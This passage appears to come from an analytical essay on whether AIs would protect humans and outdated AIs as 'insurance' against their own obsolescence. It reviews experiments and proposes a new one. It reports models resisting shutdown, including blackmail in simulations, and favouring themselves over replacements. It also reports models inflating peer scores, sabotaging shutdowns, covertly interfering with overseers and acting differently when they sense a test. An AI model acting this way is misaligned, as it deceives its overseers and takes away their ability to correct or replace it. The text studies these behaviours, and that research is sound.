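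Filan asked whether Assadi therefore expected humans to avoid extinction but lose something like 10 percent of their property in a war. Assadi thought this much more likely if humans denied AIs the right to own property. Otherwise, he expected AIs to acquire most of the world's wealth peacefully, because they would earn more and invest it. He also foresaw further wars and revolutions in which some people would lose what they own, but he expected these to occur among societies with different mixtures of humans and AIs.

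With that growth, a weaker precedent would also be enough to protect humans. If an AI expected to own 100 times what it could take from humans, rather than 20 times, s would need to be only about 0.12 for the AI to spare them.

Even a small share of a much richer world could be plenty for humans. If humans lost 10 percent of their property in each generation of AIs, they would keep only about 12 percent of it after twenty generations. But if what remained doubled in value each generation, they would still grow richer. The prices of land, food and energy would matter as much as the size of their savings, since AIs could bid for the same resources.

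These averages don't show what would happen to people who own little or nothing today. A norm against robbery gives them no income once their labour is worthless, even if every AI obeys it. They would need support from wealthier humans or from public welfare, and a government of AIs could cut welfare without violating the norm.

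## How do today's AI systems act when replacement is near or a weaker system is at stake?

No experiment found so far tests obsolescence insurance directly. A direct test would need an AI that expects newer systems to surpass it, can take something from a weaker agent, and knows whether its successors will see what it did. Existing experiments meet only some of these conditions. Researchers have told models that they face replacement, given them power over another model's fate, and had successive generations of agents play games for points. Most of what the models did has a more likely explanation than insurance.

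### Models facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where they had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also mentions corporate espionage and murder. All of these acts were simulated.

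Blackmailing an engineer could save only the model that tried it. It does not help establish a rule for how outdated systems are treated, and it gives no one a reason to spare the next model.

The models may have misbehaved without calculating what they stood to lose. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which should make no difference to a selfish calculation. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

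According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But models that do well on the test can still misbehave elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

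Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models that resist replacement would also protect other outdated systems. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to upgrade a piece of software. Each model considered every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The systems' test scores did not change between the two versions, and the replacement always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

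| Advice as the old system | Advice as the new system | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old | Keep the old | The gain is too small, or old systems deserve protection |
| Keep the old | Replace it | The model favours whichever system it is |
| Replace it | Replace it | The upgrade is worthwhile |

The researchers call the share of decisions in the middle row the self-preservation rate. It was above 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. It reached 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4 and was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models didn't always have lower rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 percent, and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 percent.

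An AI that wanted a norm protecting outdated systems would have some reason to defend the old system whether it was playing that system or its replacement. Models that often defended the old system mostly did so only when they were playing it. This is slight evidence against obsolescence insurance, because upgrading software is ordinary business rather than robbery, and the model playing the replacement had no particular reason to think about its own successor.

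Models resisted less when the replacement seemed to be a version of themselves. When researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that the new system was the old one with some further training, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent, and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent in a variant that reasons at length before answering. When they mentioned a competitor instead, both rates rose by about 5 percentage points. In a test with real names and scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89 percent of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent of the time.

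This fits Greenblatt's argument that AIs with aligned successors have little to fear. But Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether models learned this preference from knowing about product families or whether developers trained it into them. A fine-tuned version may also want something different from the original, as Salib warned.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly any challenger at least half the time, including some with worse scores. An AI this willing to be replaced wouldn't want insurance against obsolescence. The researchers suspect that safety training made Claude too deferential.

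### Models that protect other models

In 2026, researchers at the University of California reported that models sometimes protect each other from shutdown, which they called "peer preservation". They gave a model a routine task that, if completed honestly, would lead to another model being shut down. Some models inflated the other model's scores, interfered with the shutdown or tried to preserve a copy of the other model. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the prompt was about protecting the other model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang treats this behavior as a third stage after self-preservation and blackmail, and notes that the models often had no explicit incentive to do this.

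The protected model was weak in that the other model had power over it, and in some scenarios it had also failed a performance test. The scenarios did not present it as an older system that newer ones had overtaken, so they show how a model treats a vulnerable peer, which may differ from how it would treat a predecessor.

Humans seem to have received similar care. When other researchers repeated part of the study, they replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tested did not misbehave at significantly different rates to protect the human than to protect the AI, though the samples were small enough to miss a modest difference. This is mildly encouraging for humans because it gives no sign that the models favored AIs. But the human was a colleague with a job to lose, and the models had nothing to gain by getting the person fired.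 An AI that could gain great wealth by taking it from humans who don't work might treat them differently.

The behaviour looks more like loyalty than insurance. Models protected a peer more when the record showed that it had worked well with them. Under a norm based on good standing, models would also consider a peer's past conduct, but they would look at how it had treated weaker agents rather than how well it had worked with the models themselves.

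Some models also protected the peer only when they thought no humans were watching. An AI trying to set a precedent would need its successors to find out what it had done. It could hide its conduct from humans while leaving a record for other AIs, but the published accounts don't describe any model doing this.

A second Fortune (2026) article gives the researchers' possible explanations. The models may be copying humans, who protect loved ones and even strangers they empathise with. The models may also have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like "AI solidarity". The first two motives could lead them to protect humans even if they did not fear successors, but solidarity might not if it extended only to AIs.

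Newer models sometimes interfere on another model's behalf too. In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, a fictional AI company was about to alter a model in a way that would remove its ability to withdraw consent. The AI agent helping with the work had already objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20. Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly.

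The researchers warn against using these figures to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored this one to particular models. The model at risk was still under development, so concern for its welfare explains the interference better than a wish to protect outdated models.

### Agents in games with successive generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested models that companies have since replaced, but their experiment is the closest to the theory in structure. Twelve copies of one model played twelve rounds of a game in which a donor gives up resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could be repaid only by others who learned of its generosity. Donors could see how much the recipient had last given, how much the recipient's partner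 on that occasion had given before that, and so on up to three steps back.

After each game, the richest half survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails below some starting level, much like the tipping point in Li and Lukyanov's model, but five runs are too few to establish this. OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly.

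The researchers also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. This option helped Claude, although Claude used it in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. Gemini used it in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer. If AIs punished robbers as readily as Gemini punished stingy donors, they could lose more by enforcing a protective norm than they gained from it.

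As the theory predicts, cooperation depended on how much of the record donors could see. When they could see only one step back, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's slight improvement disappeared. From a longer record, donors can learn whether an agent refused to help a generous partner or a selfish one. They also learn more about how everyone else behaves, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of information helped.

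However, none of these agents needed insurance against being surpassed. At the end of each generation, the experiment removed the poorest agents and kept the richest. The new agents were copies of the same model and no more capable than the survivors. No agent was ever weak and dependent on a stronger successor, so the experiment tested whether agents reward generosity, not whether they protect the weak to secure their own safety later.

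Later experiments haven't filled this gap, and their results conflict. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in two economic games when they played several rounds and could all gain, even where standard theory predicts that selfish players wouldn't. The effect of extra reasoning also varied between studies. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in games where players contribute to a common fund, but in Migliarini and colleagues' experiment, extra reasoning made models less biased towards themselves.

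*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier study in which most groups of AI agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. It argues that such outcomes depend heavily on how researchers set up the interaction, so cooperation is not a fixed trait of a model.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated agents with different moral dispositions and found that selfish ones did badly in every setting. Some attacked one another because they expected to be attacked. Agents that repaid good treatment did best when they could easily see who was trustworthy. When trustworthiness was harder to judge, agents that helped everyone did best, partly because nobody could mistake their behaviour for selfishness.

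This result is more hopeful than the theory, in which unconditional mercy removes a selfish AI's reason to behave well. But the researchers assigned the agents' dispositions, so the simulation shows which kinds of agent survive, not whether a selfish one would choose to be kind. It includes a small game about sharing resources between generations of a family, though relatives have reasons to help each other that an AI and a rival company's later model would lack.

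An AI deciding whether to rely on its successors would also need to consider how much models change between versions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier research hadn't examined whether a company's new models keep or reverse their predecessors' patterns of cooperation.

### Why these models are a poor guide

Today's models own nothing that successors could take, so even a selfish one would have no reason to insure itself. An experimenter can give a model points, but they may matter to it only because it was told to collect them.

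Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning variant of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its self-preservation rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent. The standard variant's rate barely changed. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly interfered about as often in those runs as in the others, so these remarks don't clearly explain its behaviour.

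The hardest problem is that models have learned from human writing, much of it about loyalty, gratitude and duties to the old. A model that spared a retired AI might be imitating a decent person, and one that explained its choice as insurance might be repeating an argument it had read. The difference matters because developers might train away imitated kindness, or an AI might lose it as its values drifted, but a selfish motive would remain for as long as the incentives did.

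### An experiment that would test the motive

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the incentives while keeping the choice the same. The design below is a suggestion, and no one is known to have run it.

Agents arrive one at a time, and after each there is a 90 percent chance of another. Every agent holds 10 points, which it needs to finish a long task later on. When it arrives, it can rob one weak party that also holds 10 points. The robber gains only 2 of them, and the rest are lost. The researchers vary three things:

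- The next agent either can rob this one or has no power over it.
- The next agent either sees how this one treated the weak party or doesn't.
- The weak party is either an older AI or a human, ideally a real volunteer who would lose a small payment.

If an agent can be robbed by the next one, it should spare the weak party only if doing so raises its chance of safety by more than about 22 percentage points. If the next agent has no power over it, a selfish agent should always rob the weak party. The important comparison is therefore how much more often agents spare the weak when their successors can see the record. Neither side has predicted the results of such an experiment, but these predictions seem to follow from their arguments.

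| Explanation | Effect of a visible record on sparing old AIs | Effect on sparing humans |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance that covers humans, as Barnett and Assadi argue | More sparing, but only if successors can rob the agent | The same |
| A norm for AIs only, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests | More sparing, but only if successors can rob the agent | None |
| Kindness or imitation of human kindness | Little or none | Little or none |
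| A wish to look good | More sparing, even if successors have no power | The same |
| Selfishness with no expectation of a norm | None, because agents always rob | None |

The same experiment could estimate s, the weight that robbing a human carries as a precedent relative to robbing an old AI. Suppose successors spare 90 percent of agents with clean records, 60 percent of those that robbed an old AI and 80 percent of those that robbed a human. Robbing an old AI then lowers an agent's chance of being spared by 30 percentage points and robbing a human lowers it by 10, so s is about a third. With these payoffs, a selfish agent would spare old AIs and rob humans.

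Testing Greenblatt's objection would require one more condition, in which the agent learns that its successor is a fine-tuned version of itself. If he is right, the record should matter less to that agent. The researchers should also mix models from different companies, because copies of one model may cooperate simply because they recognise each other. They should avoid words such as "retired" or "elderly", which might prompt a model to imitate human manners towards old people.

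The experiment would be worth running both with and without an explanation of the insurance argument. In Offerman, Potters and Verbon's experiment, human players gave more often after a similar explanation. If a visible record changed the models' behaviour only after an explanation, that would suggest that they can follow the argument but don't think of it unprompted, though more capable AIs might not need the explanation. The researchers should also ask each model beforehand which choice would earn it more points under each set of rules, since the choices of a model that gets this wrong would reveal little about its motives.
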